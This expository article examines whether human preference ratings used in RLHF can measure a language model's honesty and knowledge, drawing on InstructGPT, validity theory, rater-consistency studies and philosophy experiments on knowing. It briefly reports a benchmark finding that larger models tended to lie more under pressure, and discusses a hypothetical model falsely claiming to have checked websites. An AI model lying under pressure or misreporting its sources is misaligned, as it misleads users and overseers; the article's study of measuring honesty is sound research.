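# Human preference ratings as measures of a language model's honesty and knowledge

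## What raters are asked to measure

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of several answers from a language model is best, or of how good one answer is overall. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these ratings because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule. An attribute rating is a person's score for one named quality of an answer, such as correctness, honesty or helpfulness.

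Developers use human preference ratings to compare and train language models. High ratings show that a model is knowledgeable and honest only if raters respond to those qualities themselves, and not to things that often accompany them, such as a confident tone.

### Comparing models and training them

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human ratings both to train models and to evaluate them. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, then used this material to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, into a family of models called InstructGPT. To test the results, they again asked raters which answers they preferred. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the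 numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-3 itself.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on good examples of questions with answers, until it answers questions itself.
2. They collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.
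3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, the reward model judges answers in place of human raters. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. This kind of reward model gives each answer a single number, so a distinction that raters had in mind affects this step only if it changes that number. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside newer training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and says preference training is mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

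Raters' preferences therefore guide the training and also serve as a measure of its success. To support their claims about truthfulness, however, Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3.

Preference comparisons also need more data than researchers usually gather. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons in large preference datasets show small margins, so an inconclusive result often means that there were too few judgments, not that the models are equally good. Collecting more judgments would show which model people prefer, but not what they were responding to.

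### Truth, belief and knowledge

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give formal definitions of three properties that everyday talk about honest machines tends to run together. Each is a condition on every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.

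A system is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its beliefs. An honest system that is also free from delusion, meaning that it believes only what is true, must be truthful. An honest but deluded system will state falsehoods in good faith. Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness and freedom from delusion as matters of degree in practice, because nobody can say much without ever being wrong. They also point out that a system that has no beliefs and never states anything trivially satisfies all three definitions. Developers therefore also have to ask for informative answers, which means making the system more likely to state a truth when someone asks for it.

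Knowing something takes more than not being wrong about it. If a person guesses a country's capital correctly, few people would say that she knew it. A knowledge attribution is a judgment that a person or system knows something.

Calibration is how closely confidence, stated or perceived, matches the actual rate of being right. It is a property of many answers taken together. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated system makes with 70% confidence are true. Evans and colleagues count calibration as part of "broad truthfulness", along with not using true statements to mislead. Their formal definition covers only the narrower aim of not stating falsehoods.

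An answer is appropriate if the model should give it in that situation, whether or not it is true. A guess that is welcome in a pub quiz may be inappropriate when someone is addressing a legal document.

### The capital of Palau

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Palau. The answer is Ngerulmud, which replaced Koror in 2006. Koror is an easy mistake because it is still the main commercial centre, while Ngerulmud has no permanent residents.

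Four models answer a question about the capital of Palau. The first gives Koror a probability near 100% and names it. The second gives Ngerulmud a 70% chance and names it with a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim. The third gives Ngerulmud only a 40% chance but names it without a hedge. The fourth has no favoured candidate and replies that it does not know.

| Answer | Truth | Honesty | Knowledge | Calibration | Appropriateness |
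|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Koror" (almost certain) | False | Honest | Does not know | Overconfident | Poor: misinforms the user |
| "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure" (70%) | True | Honest | Open to dispute | Good | Good for most purposes |
| "It's Ngerulmud" (40%) | True | Not honest | Does not know | Overconfident | Depends on what an error would cost |
| "I don't know" (no favoured answer) | No claim about Palau | Honest | Does not know | Good | Safe, but of little use |

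One answer cannot establish calibration, so the calibration column records only whether the answer would help or hurt calibration over many answers. The "not honest" verdict assumes that believing something means thinking it more likely true than false. Someone could object that Ngerulmud might still be the model's best guess at 40%, so the model's fault is overstatement rather than dishonesty. The objection has some force, so a rater needs a definition of belief to settle the honesty column.

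A rater might rank the unhedged "It's Ngerulmud" first, then the hedged answer, then "I don't know", then "It's Koror". A rater who checked the capital and likes short answers would produce this order, and so would one who thinks that a confident model must know its subject. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, while a table with a row for each answer and five yes-or-no columns can be filled in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million. Many different tables must therefore fit any one ranking, and a single choice between two answers gives even less information. Repeating the choice with a thousand raters would establish the ranking but would not reduce the uncertainty about the table.

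Researchers who ask raters for their reasons find that some raters combine several criteria. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a dataset of human preferences with short written justifications and reports a keyword search of them. About 49% of the justifications contained a word linked to correctness, about 50% a word linked to coherence and 31% a word linked to length. Keyword counts are crude, but these shares add up to more than 100%, so some raters gave more than one kind of reason for a single preference.

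Statistics can help separate the qualities that affect a rating if researchers measure each one independently, but so far they have helped only a little. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how strongly features such as relevance, coherence and length were associated with people's first ratings in a conversation. Length had the strongest association, although the survey of people's priorities had not asked about it. The estimates correctly predicted later choices between two answers from the same model in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

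Raters may also understand the question differently from one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could give the same answer the same score every time, so a test of consistency would not reveal the difference. In the Palau case, raters might disagree over the hedged answer because one takes "better" to mean "more likely to be right" and another takes it to mean "safer to act on".

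### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what to do when a test is meant to measure an attribute that nobody can observe directly, which they call a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after.

Their example is a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and further evidence is needed to tell which. If the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, and are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, the test more likely measures anxiety. By the same reasoning, an honesty rating has construct validity only if a flat answer such as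 "It's Ngerulmud" scores higher when the model is 99% sure than when it is 40% sure.

Researchers can test a measure's criterion validity when an accepted independent standard exists. They correlate the measure with that standard, which they may obtain at the same time or later. Ratings of correctness have such a standard in the Palau case, since anyone can look up the seat of government and count how many raters marked "It's Koror" as wrong.

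Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that measures need both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods of measuring the same quality agree. Honesty ratings of the four Palau answers would have it if they agreed with a separate check, such as asking each model the question again in neutral words and comparing the replies. Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different qualities differ when the qualities themselves differ. The sincere answer "It's Koror" tests this, because it should score low for truth and high for honesty.

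Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren judged one another's character and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The children's ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy and .78 with their ratings of "school drive", but only .12 with the association test's measure of honesty. The association test had a reliability of only .38, against .80 for the ratings, so even a perfect match between the underlying traits would have produced a correlation of about .55 (the square root of .38 × .80), still far above the observed .12. Ratings of different traits by the same method agreed much better than measurements of the same trait by different methods. One cause of this pattern, long known to psychologists, is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every specific score. The study involved children judging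 children, so applying it to people who judge chatbots is an inference.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They recommend that researchers define a concept explicitly before building anything to measure it. Otherwise, they warn, paid raters rely on their own understandings, which may contradict one another. They also say that measures of related concepts should be neither nearly identical nor wildly different. Truth and honesty are related because a system that is honest and mostly right will mostly state truths, so some correlation between the two ratings is not a problem.

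Published definitions of honesty differ enough to change which answers in the Palau table count as honest. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate", so the sincere answer "It's Koror" fails. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model score honesty by whether the response accurately reflects the user's request, which does not depend on belief. Comparing a measure with a second one will not reveal this problem if both are based on the same mistake. Yet *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of research that uses language models as measuring instruments, found that such comparisons, called convergent checks, dominate validation in that field.

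### Why honesty is harder to rate than truth

A rater can check a model's answer about the capital of Palau by looking it up, but nobody can look up what the model believed when it answered. If one model is 99% sure the capital is Ngerulmud and another is 40% sure, and both reply "It's Ngerulmud", the rater sees the same answer. The honesty scores can then differ only by chance, however careful the rater is. "I don't know" is ambiguous in the same way, because a model could say it while withholding an answer it was sure of.

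A conversation sometimes gives raters more evidence than a single answer does. If a model names Koror as Palau's capital and then Ngerulmud two questions later, a rater can see the contradiction, though the model may have corrected a mistake.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Researchers disagree about whether models have measurable beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. If a model's answers are inconsistent, the benchmark classifies it as having no belief and does not count its statement as a lie. The 40% model might well fall into that category, so this procedure may not agree with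 the table above.

This definition separates honesty, scored by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its beliefs, from accuracy, scored by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) but tended to be less honest (−.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test put them under pressure to lie, which a plain question about Palau does not. Even so, the opposite trends are strong evidence that a test of factual accuracy cannot stand in for a test of honesty.

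Evans and colleagues conclude that standards for AI should aim first at truthfulness, because outsiders can check it without settling what a model believes. They also see a danger in rewarding honesty alone. If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and penalizes it for dishonesty, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. Raters who mistakenly think Koror is the capital of Palau could create these incentives, and the resulting model would be honest when it repeated their mistake to users.

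## How rating instructions and scales are designed

A rating instrument consists of the instructions, the wording of the rating question, the scale, the display, the time and tools raters are given, and the choice of raters. Changing any of these can change the same answer's score. Honesty ratings are especially sensitive to such changes because raters cannot make up for a poor rating question by checking what the model believed.

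### What developers told their raters

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a scheme many developers have since adopted. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scheme's account of honesty, which combines truthfulness with calibration. An assistant should give accurate information, be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and express its uncertainty without misleading people.

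Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the scheme in 2022. They chose to let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves rather than define the words. The team also did not remove raters for disagreeing with one another, as Coyne recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). They hoped that varied judgments from a crowd would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked ones.

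Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters narrower questions about Sparrow, a chatbot they presented in 2022. According to Coyne, the raters decided whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. A rater can spot financial advice by reading the answer. Raters could just as easily apply a rule against one kind of falsehood, such as claiming to have eaten breakfast, because everyone knows that chatbots do not eat. But they would have no way to apply a rule against stating what the model does not believe.

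For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave raters written instructions with definitions, examples and rules for settling conflicts between the qualities being rated. They revised the instructions during the project and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

These instruments date from 2021 and 2022. Companies may now use quite different ones, but outsiders have trouble finding out. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's alignment reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

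### Why InstructGPT's raters judged truthfulness

Ouyang and colleagues started from a framework like Askell's but asked raters whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. They replaced honesty with truthfulness because measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's answer with its "belief", which they could not infer. They measured truthfulness with the TruthfulQA questions and by counting how often a model made up information when it was supposed to rely on a text it was given. They acknowledged that these measures covered only a small part of truthfulness.

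The substitution gave raters a question they could answer, but it also changed which answers deserve a high score. In one example from the instructions, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should correct the false premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. If a model were unsure whether she had gone to jail, that hedge would be honest, but raters would still have to mark it down.

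While collecting training data for InstructGPT, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed this order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A rater who compares "It's Koror" with "I don't know" might therefore favour the attempt in training and the admission of ignorance in the evaluation. The reversal made the final test more demanding for InstructGPT. But because raters were told to put helpfulness first in training, those rankings are a poor record of which answers they considered true.

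Under an exception to the evaluation rule, raters were to prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and outside high-stakes areas such as medicine, law, therapy and loan applications. Suppose one answer gives a useful history of Palau's capital but misdates the move to Ngerulmud by a year, while another gives only the capital's name. Raters could prefer the history in a conversation about travel but the name alone in one about a legal document. A researcher who found this pattern might take it for a stakes effect, a change in what raters think the model knows, when the raters might only have been following their instructions.

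Under the instructions, raters decided borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a judgment of appropriateness, which raters can make without deciding whether the model knew anything.

### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

Instructions can be prescriptive or descriptive. In prescriptive annotation, the researchers define a word such as "honest" and raters apply that definition to new cases. In descriptive annotation, raters use their own understanding of the word, which the researchers want to learn about. Bai's open instruction was descriptive, while InstructGPT's definitions and priorities were largely prescriptive.

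If two raters disagree under a prescriptive instruction, either the instruction is unclear or at least one of them has misapplied it. Under a descriptive instruction, both may have reported their views correctly, and averaging their scores hides the difference.

Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. The selected raters later agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group who had not been screened agreed on 77.3%, so screening did not visibly raise agreement. Higher agreement would show only that raters were applying the same standard, which could be the wrong one for honesty.

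Coyne says a rater can play three roles, which are to extend the developer's judgment to new cases, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The wording of a question can push a rater towards one of these roles. The table adapts Coyne's kinds of wording to the answer "It's Ngerulmud".

| Rater's role | Possible question | What the rating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | "Does this answer fit our honesty policy?" | Fit with the policy, as the rater understands it |
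| Give evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, is this answer true?" | Truth, as far as the rater knows about Palau |
| Give evidence about public opinion | "Would most people call this answer honest?" | The rater's guess about other people |
| Exercise authority for the public | "Should the model be able to answer like this?" | Appropriateness |

All four questions are reasonable, but none of them lets the rater see how sure the model was.

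The roles also call for different raters. Coyne recommends people with relevant expertise for judging whether a medical dose is correct, and a representative sample of the public for deciding whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. The question of who won has a factual answer, but deciding whether the model should give it is partly political. If a developer asks one group of raters only whether answers are "good", the ratings may mix judgments of fact with opinions about policy.

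Coyne thinks many instructions leave raters to guess their role, including the InstructGPT instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This is a little harsh on InstructGPT, whose raters also received definitions and examples, although their instructions ended with a direction to use their best judgment. Coyne suggests that confusion about their role may partly explain low agreement between raters, but says researchers still need to test how instructions affect ratings. For now, the argument relies on survey research, where small changes in wording can substantially change people's answers.

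### Choices, scores and ties

Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one task produces many comparisons. The researchers then trained the reward model to give each answer a number r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have the same number, the statistical model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A's number is higher by 1, the predicted share for A is about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both numbers would not change it. For the same reason, a comparison cannot show that both answers are bad. If one language model names Koror as Palau's capital and another invents a town, the better false answer still wins the comparison.

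An absolute scale can record that both answers are poor. InstructGPT's raters also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. But one person's 5 may be another's 3. Scores can also conflict with choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic research on "preference reversals", in which people choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher numerical rating. If the same thing happens with chatbot answers, which of two models appears more honest could depend on whether raters choose between answers or score them.

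Rating instructions also need to define ties. InstructGPT's raters were told to mark two answers as tied if they had different faults and it was unclear which would do more harm to a user. A tie can therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that the rater cannot tell which is better. The training formula assumes that every pair has a winner and a loser, so it cannot represent either kind of tie.

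A "cannot tell" option would be more informative for honesty, since it is often the correct response to a flat statement. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. InstructGPT's raters could skip a prompt if the user's request was very unclear, but they had to answer yes or no on whether an answer contained made-up information. If an honesty question used that format, researchers could not tell guesses from informed judgments in the data.

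On the form, raters judged each answer's overall quality and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it contained made-up information, gave harmful advice or suited a customer assistant. None of the questions was about honesty. Separate questions preserve distinctions that a single score loses, if raters can tell the qualities apart. But the reward model was trained on the rankings, not on the answers to these questions.

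*Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that a language model had rated. Two general-purpose reward models matched the original choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety matched it in only 45.2%. The labels apparently favoured helpfulness when it conflicted with safety, but the labels alone didn't show this. The comparison used no human ratings and did not test honesty, though a single human preference could hide a conflict between honesty and helpfulness in the same way.

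### Order, time, sources and expertise

InstructGPT's form put the overall score before the specific questions. A rater who has just given an answer 7 out of 7 may be reluctant to report that it contains made-up information, which would be an example of the halo effect described earlier. If the specific questions came first, a rater who had just noticed a fault might give it too much weight in the overall score. Raters may also favour whichever answer they read first or last. Randomizing the order of the answers stops one model from gaining a consistent advantage, although each individual choice may still depend on the order.

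More time helps raters judge correctness much more than it helps them judge honesty. In ten seconds, a rater can judge whether an answer such as "It's Koror" sounds plausible, and in two minutes they can look up whether it's true. Judging honesty also requires knowing how confident the model was, which a rater can't look up.

Access to sources also affects what ratings measure. Ouyang and colleagues counted made-up information only in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where raters could compare the answer with the original. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These figures are easier to interpret than a general rating of truthfulness, but they cover a narrower failing, since a model can faithfully summarize an article that is itself wrong.

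The right source would also make some honesty judgments easier. If a model claims to have checked three websites, a rater can use a log of its actions to see whether it did, though the log does not reveal everything the model believed. An encyclopedia would not help with this claim because it does not record what the model did.

Expertise helps most with facts that ordinary raters cannot easily look up. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous dose that other people would accept, but cannot tell from the dose alone whether the model made a sincere mistake. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters for their ability to recognize sensitive content, respond to it well, and rank answers as the researchers did. The selection criteria included no test of specialist knowledge.

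### A rubric that combines three qualities

A more detailed rubric does not necessarily measure honesty better. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) includes a 0-to-4 honesty rubric for language models that act as judges, though its wording would also make sense to a human rater. It describes honesty as sincerity about capabilities, sources and limitations.

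The rubric combines three qualities:

- **Disclosure:** whether the answer admits relevant limitations.
- **Certainty:** whether it avoids sounding more certain than it should.
- **Provenance:** whether it describes truthfully where its information came from and what the model did to get it.

An answer can score between 1.0 and 1.9 because it leaves out an important limitation, overstates its certainty or is vague about its sources. A developer who sees a score of 1.5 cannot tell which of these happened, and so does not know whether to, for example, add a missing caveat or remove a false claim about sources.

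In the Palau example, a judge who sees only the answer can misjudge the model's honesty. Suppose a model that is 99% sure replies, "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure." It has misrepresented its confidence, yet the judge could reward it for being open about uncertainty. Now suppose a model answers, "I checked online, and it's Ngerulmud," without having checked anything. The rubric caps that answer at 0.9 even though the capital is correct. The cap is sensible and separates honesty from truth, but to apply it, a judge must know that the model did not go online.

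Some of the rubric's examples are also outdated. It lists browsing and running code as actions a model cannot perform, but many chatbots can now do both. A judge who followed the rubric literally could therefore mark down a response that truthfully reports a web search.

Sprejer and colleagues tell the honesty judge to leave factual correctness to a separate truthfulness rubric, but both rubrics reward acknowledging uncertainty and penalize made-up citations. Their scores would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if a judge applied each rubric perfectly. To test discriminant validity, a researcher would first have to remove the shared criteria.

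The researchers then tried to predict overall scores from the scores of ten such judges, and the honesty judge was among those that contributed least to the prediction. The overall scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a professor, a chief executive and a child, so the result is not evidence of how much real people care about honesty or how they would use the rubric.

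### Ratings from people with no settled opinion

Clear wording may not be enough if raters have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer survey questions without holding any view, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers on some political issues changed almost at random when interviewers asked again later.

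One classification divides ratings into four types. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real preference. A constructed preference is one the rater forms while answering, so it may change with the wording or context. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects a view the rater holds, even if that view is not yet firm.

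The study reanalysed two existing datasets to look for these types. PRISM contains people's preference scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. The study compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, far above the overall 20%, which suggests that people with many pairs were more consistent than people with few.

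The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

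These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on content. If a greeting gives people no basis for a preference, an inconsistent rating of it counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. The examples show that the same person can give the same answer very different scores, but they are weaker evidence about why.

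PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common such differences are across other prompts.

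The more consistent half of raters in PluriHarms scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But high scores could themselves produce consistency, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would make a better reward model.

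Neither dataset measures honesty, so any conclusion about honesty ratings is an inference. The closest parallel is probably the greeting, because a person who must score "It's Ngerulmud" for honesty, with no information about the model's confidence, also has little to base a number on. Ratings of whether Ngerulmud is the capital should be steadier, because raters can look it up. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

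### The case for simple scales

D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a combination of survey research, because developers collect and combine people's judgments, and content moderation, because those judgments help decide what a model will produce or withhold. They find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in construct validity, in defining the population that raters represent, and in combining and interpreting raters' answers. An unclear honesty question therefore affects both the research and the model, because the answers become a policy about what the model may tell people.

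Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the words "helpful, harmless and honest". They argue that later researchers adopted these words without settling what they meant, and often equated honesty with truthfulness. Raters also have a reason to give the answers they think their employers want, so even an open question may not reveal their own views.

They also argue that language models cannot express uncertainty honestly because the models cannot introspect. Whether models can introspect is disputed, but the criticism of the ratings does not depend on it, because a rater who reads "I'm not sure" cannot tell whether the phrase reflects the model's uncertainty or is simply a likely sequence of words.

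Askell and colleagues defended their three criteria as "simple and memorable" and thought they captured most of what people want from an AI system. They also acknowledged that the criteria were partly subjective, and that anyone who deployed a system would have to take responsibility for the definitions they used. Raters can remember three words through hundreds of tasks, whereas a long rubric takes time to learn and may lead them to look for the listed faults and miss others. An open-ended question also lets raters object to something the researchers did not anticipate, and it avoids imposing the developer's view on every case.

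These advantages are greatest when the developer wants to know people's reactions, as with tone or clarity, and smaller for honesty. Using more raters can average out individual carelessness, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share. A simple scale can also be used with a specific question, such as "Did the model claim to use a source that it did not use?" Raters can choose "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and with a record of the model's actions they could answer as easily as they would answer "Which response is better?"

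## Truth, evidence and stakes in judgments that someone knows

Raters who judge whether a language model knows something use a concept of knowledge they learned by applying it to people. Psychologists and philosophers study this concept by giving people short stories and asking whether a character knows a particular fact. All the experiments in this section concern human characters, so any conclusion about ratings of AI systems is an inference from them.

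### Truth, belief and justification

A long-standing account in philosophy defines knowledge as justified true belief. On this account, a doctor knows that a drug works only if it does work, she believes that it works, and she has good reason to believe it. If she guessed, or if her evidence was good but the drug does not work, she did not know.

Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The Folk Conception of Knowledge*, tested whether people count a justified belief as knowledge when it is true only by luck. In one of their stories, Peter leaves his watch on a table while he showers. A burglar steals it and puts an identical watch in its place. Peter still believes that there is a watch on the table, which is true only because the burglar left one. Most participants said that he knew, while few said that a character knew something false. Other researchers, however, have found that people tend to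 deny knowledge in stories of this kind. The stories also combine strong evidence with a lucky truth, which is rare in everyday life, so we can learn little from them about how people treat weak evidence or confident mistakes.

Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, tested those combinations in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description independently to estimate how much each one changes people's answers. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The 1,295 participants, who resembled the US population in age, gender and party affiliation, each read 16 descriptions of a man called Steve and judged whether he knew a claim. The claim was either that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change, which is politically contested, or that an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists, which is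 not.

The descriptions differed in whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain about it, and how strong his evidence was. His evidence came from either scientific studies, friends in his own political party, or acquaintances in the opposing one.

| Steve's situation | Estimated share who said he knew |
|---|---|
| Confident, claim true, weak scientific evidence (astrophysics) | 74% |
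| Confident, claim false | 47–50%, depending on the evidence |
| Uncertain, claim true, strong scientific evidence | 31% |
| Uncertain, claim true, evidence from friends or acquaintances | 21–25% |

Averaged over the other features, making Steve uncertain instead of confident lowered the share by 42 percentage points. Making the claim true instead of false raised it by 18 points. Replacing strong scientific evidence with any of the other five kinds lowered it by 7 to 9 points for astrophysics and 4 to 6 points for climate change. Describing Steve as open-minded made no detectable difference.

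Fischer and colleagues conclude that the everyday concept is closer to "Strong Belief with optional Truth" than to justified true belief. They say in the abstract that more than half of participants said Steve knew falsehoods when he was confident, but their estimates are slightly under half. The results for evidence are also less clear than the summary suggests. None of the climate change estimates was statistically significant, but all five were in the same direction as those for astrophysics, and the two topics did not differ reliably, so people may well give evidence a small weight rather than none.

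Belief had a large effect partly because of how the descriptions expressed it. In ordinary English, saying that Steve is uncertain whether emissions accelerate climate change comes close to saying that he does not know it. The experiment therefore shows that expressed confidence strongly affects whether people say Steve knows the claim, but it does not show that they first ask whether he believes it and then decide whether he knows it.

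There is also reason to doubt that half of the participants thought a person can know something false. People sometimes describe a situation from a character's point of view, a habit called protagonist projection. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues give the example of someone who says that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until doctors discovered that bacteria did. The speaker means that people used to be sure of this, not that it was true. Participants who said that Steve knew a false claim may likewise have meant that he was sure of it.

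### The bank cases

Philosophers have long argued about whether knowledge also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Their best-known examples are the bank cases. In the version Rose and colleagues used, Bob and his wife want to deposit some money on a Friday afternoon, but the queues at the bank are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

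In the low-stakes version, depositing the money straight away is not especially important. In the high-stakes version, the couple have written a very large and important cheque, which the bank will refuse if the money is not in their account by Monday. Bob's evidence is the same in both versions. Many philosophers have thought that Bob knows in the low-stakes version that the bank will be open, but not in the high-stakes version.

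Stakes can be defined more exactly as the difference between how well an action turns out if a claim is true and how badly it turns out if the claim is false. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, adopt a definition of this kind. For Bob, the action is driving home and the claim is that the bank will open on Saturday. If P is the probability that it opens and L is the loss if it doesn't, driving home has an expected loss of

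(1 − P) × L.

Suppose that P is 0.9 and that queuing now means 1 unit of inconvenience. If L is 5, driving home has an expected loss of 0.5, so Bob should go home. If L is 100, the expected loss is 10, so he should queue. Raising L changes what Bob should do without changing how likely he is to be right. Philosophers disagree about whether it also changes what he knows.

Contextualists think that the word "know" requires more evidence in some conversations than in others, so the stakes for the person using the word can matter. Subject-sensitive invariantists think that the stakes that matter are those of the person said to know something. Classical invariantists reject both views, but they allow that stakes can change people's opinions about that person's evidence or confidence, and so their opinions about whether the person knows.

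### Questions that fix the evidence

An evidence-fixed question describes a character's evidence and asks whether the character knows. Rose and colleagues asked 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries questions of this kind about Bob. Each person read one version of the story in the local language and first answered whether depositing the money was important. The researchers analysed only the 3,530 people who answered this correctly, so participants are unlikely to have overlooked the stakes.

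In the low-stakes version, 85% of participants said Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true, compared with 82% in the high-stakes version. A stricter question was designed to discourage protagonist projection, which here means answering from Bob's point of view. Participants had to choose whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows, and 63% chose "knows" in the low-stakes version and 58% in the high-stakes version.

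Both differences were statistically significant but very small. On the simpler question, only Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan individually showed a significant effect, and one such result among 19 sites would be expected by chance. On the stricter question, only Germany and the United States did. Changing the question lowered knowledge attributions by more than 20 points, far more than changing the stakes did. A similar change might also have lowered the share who said that Steve knew a false claim.

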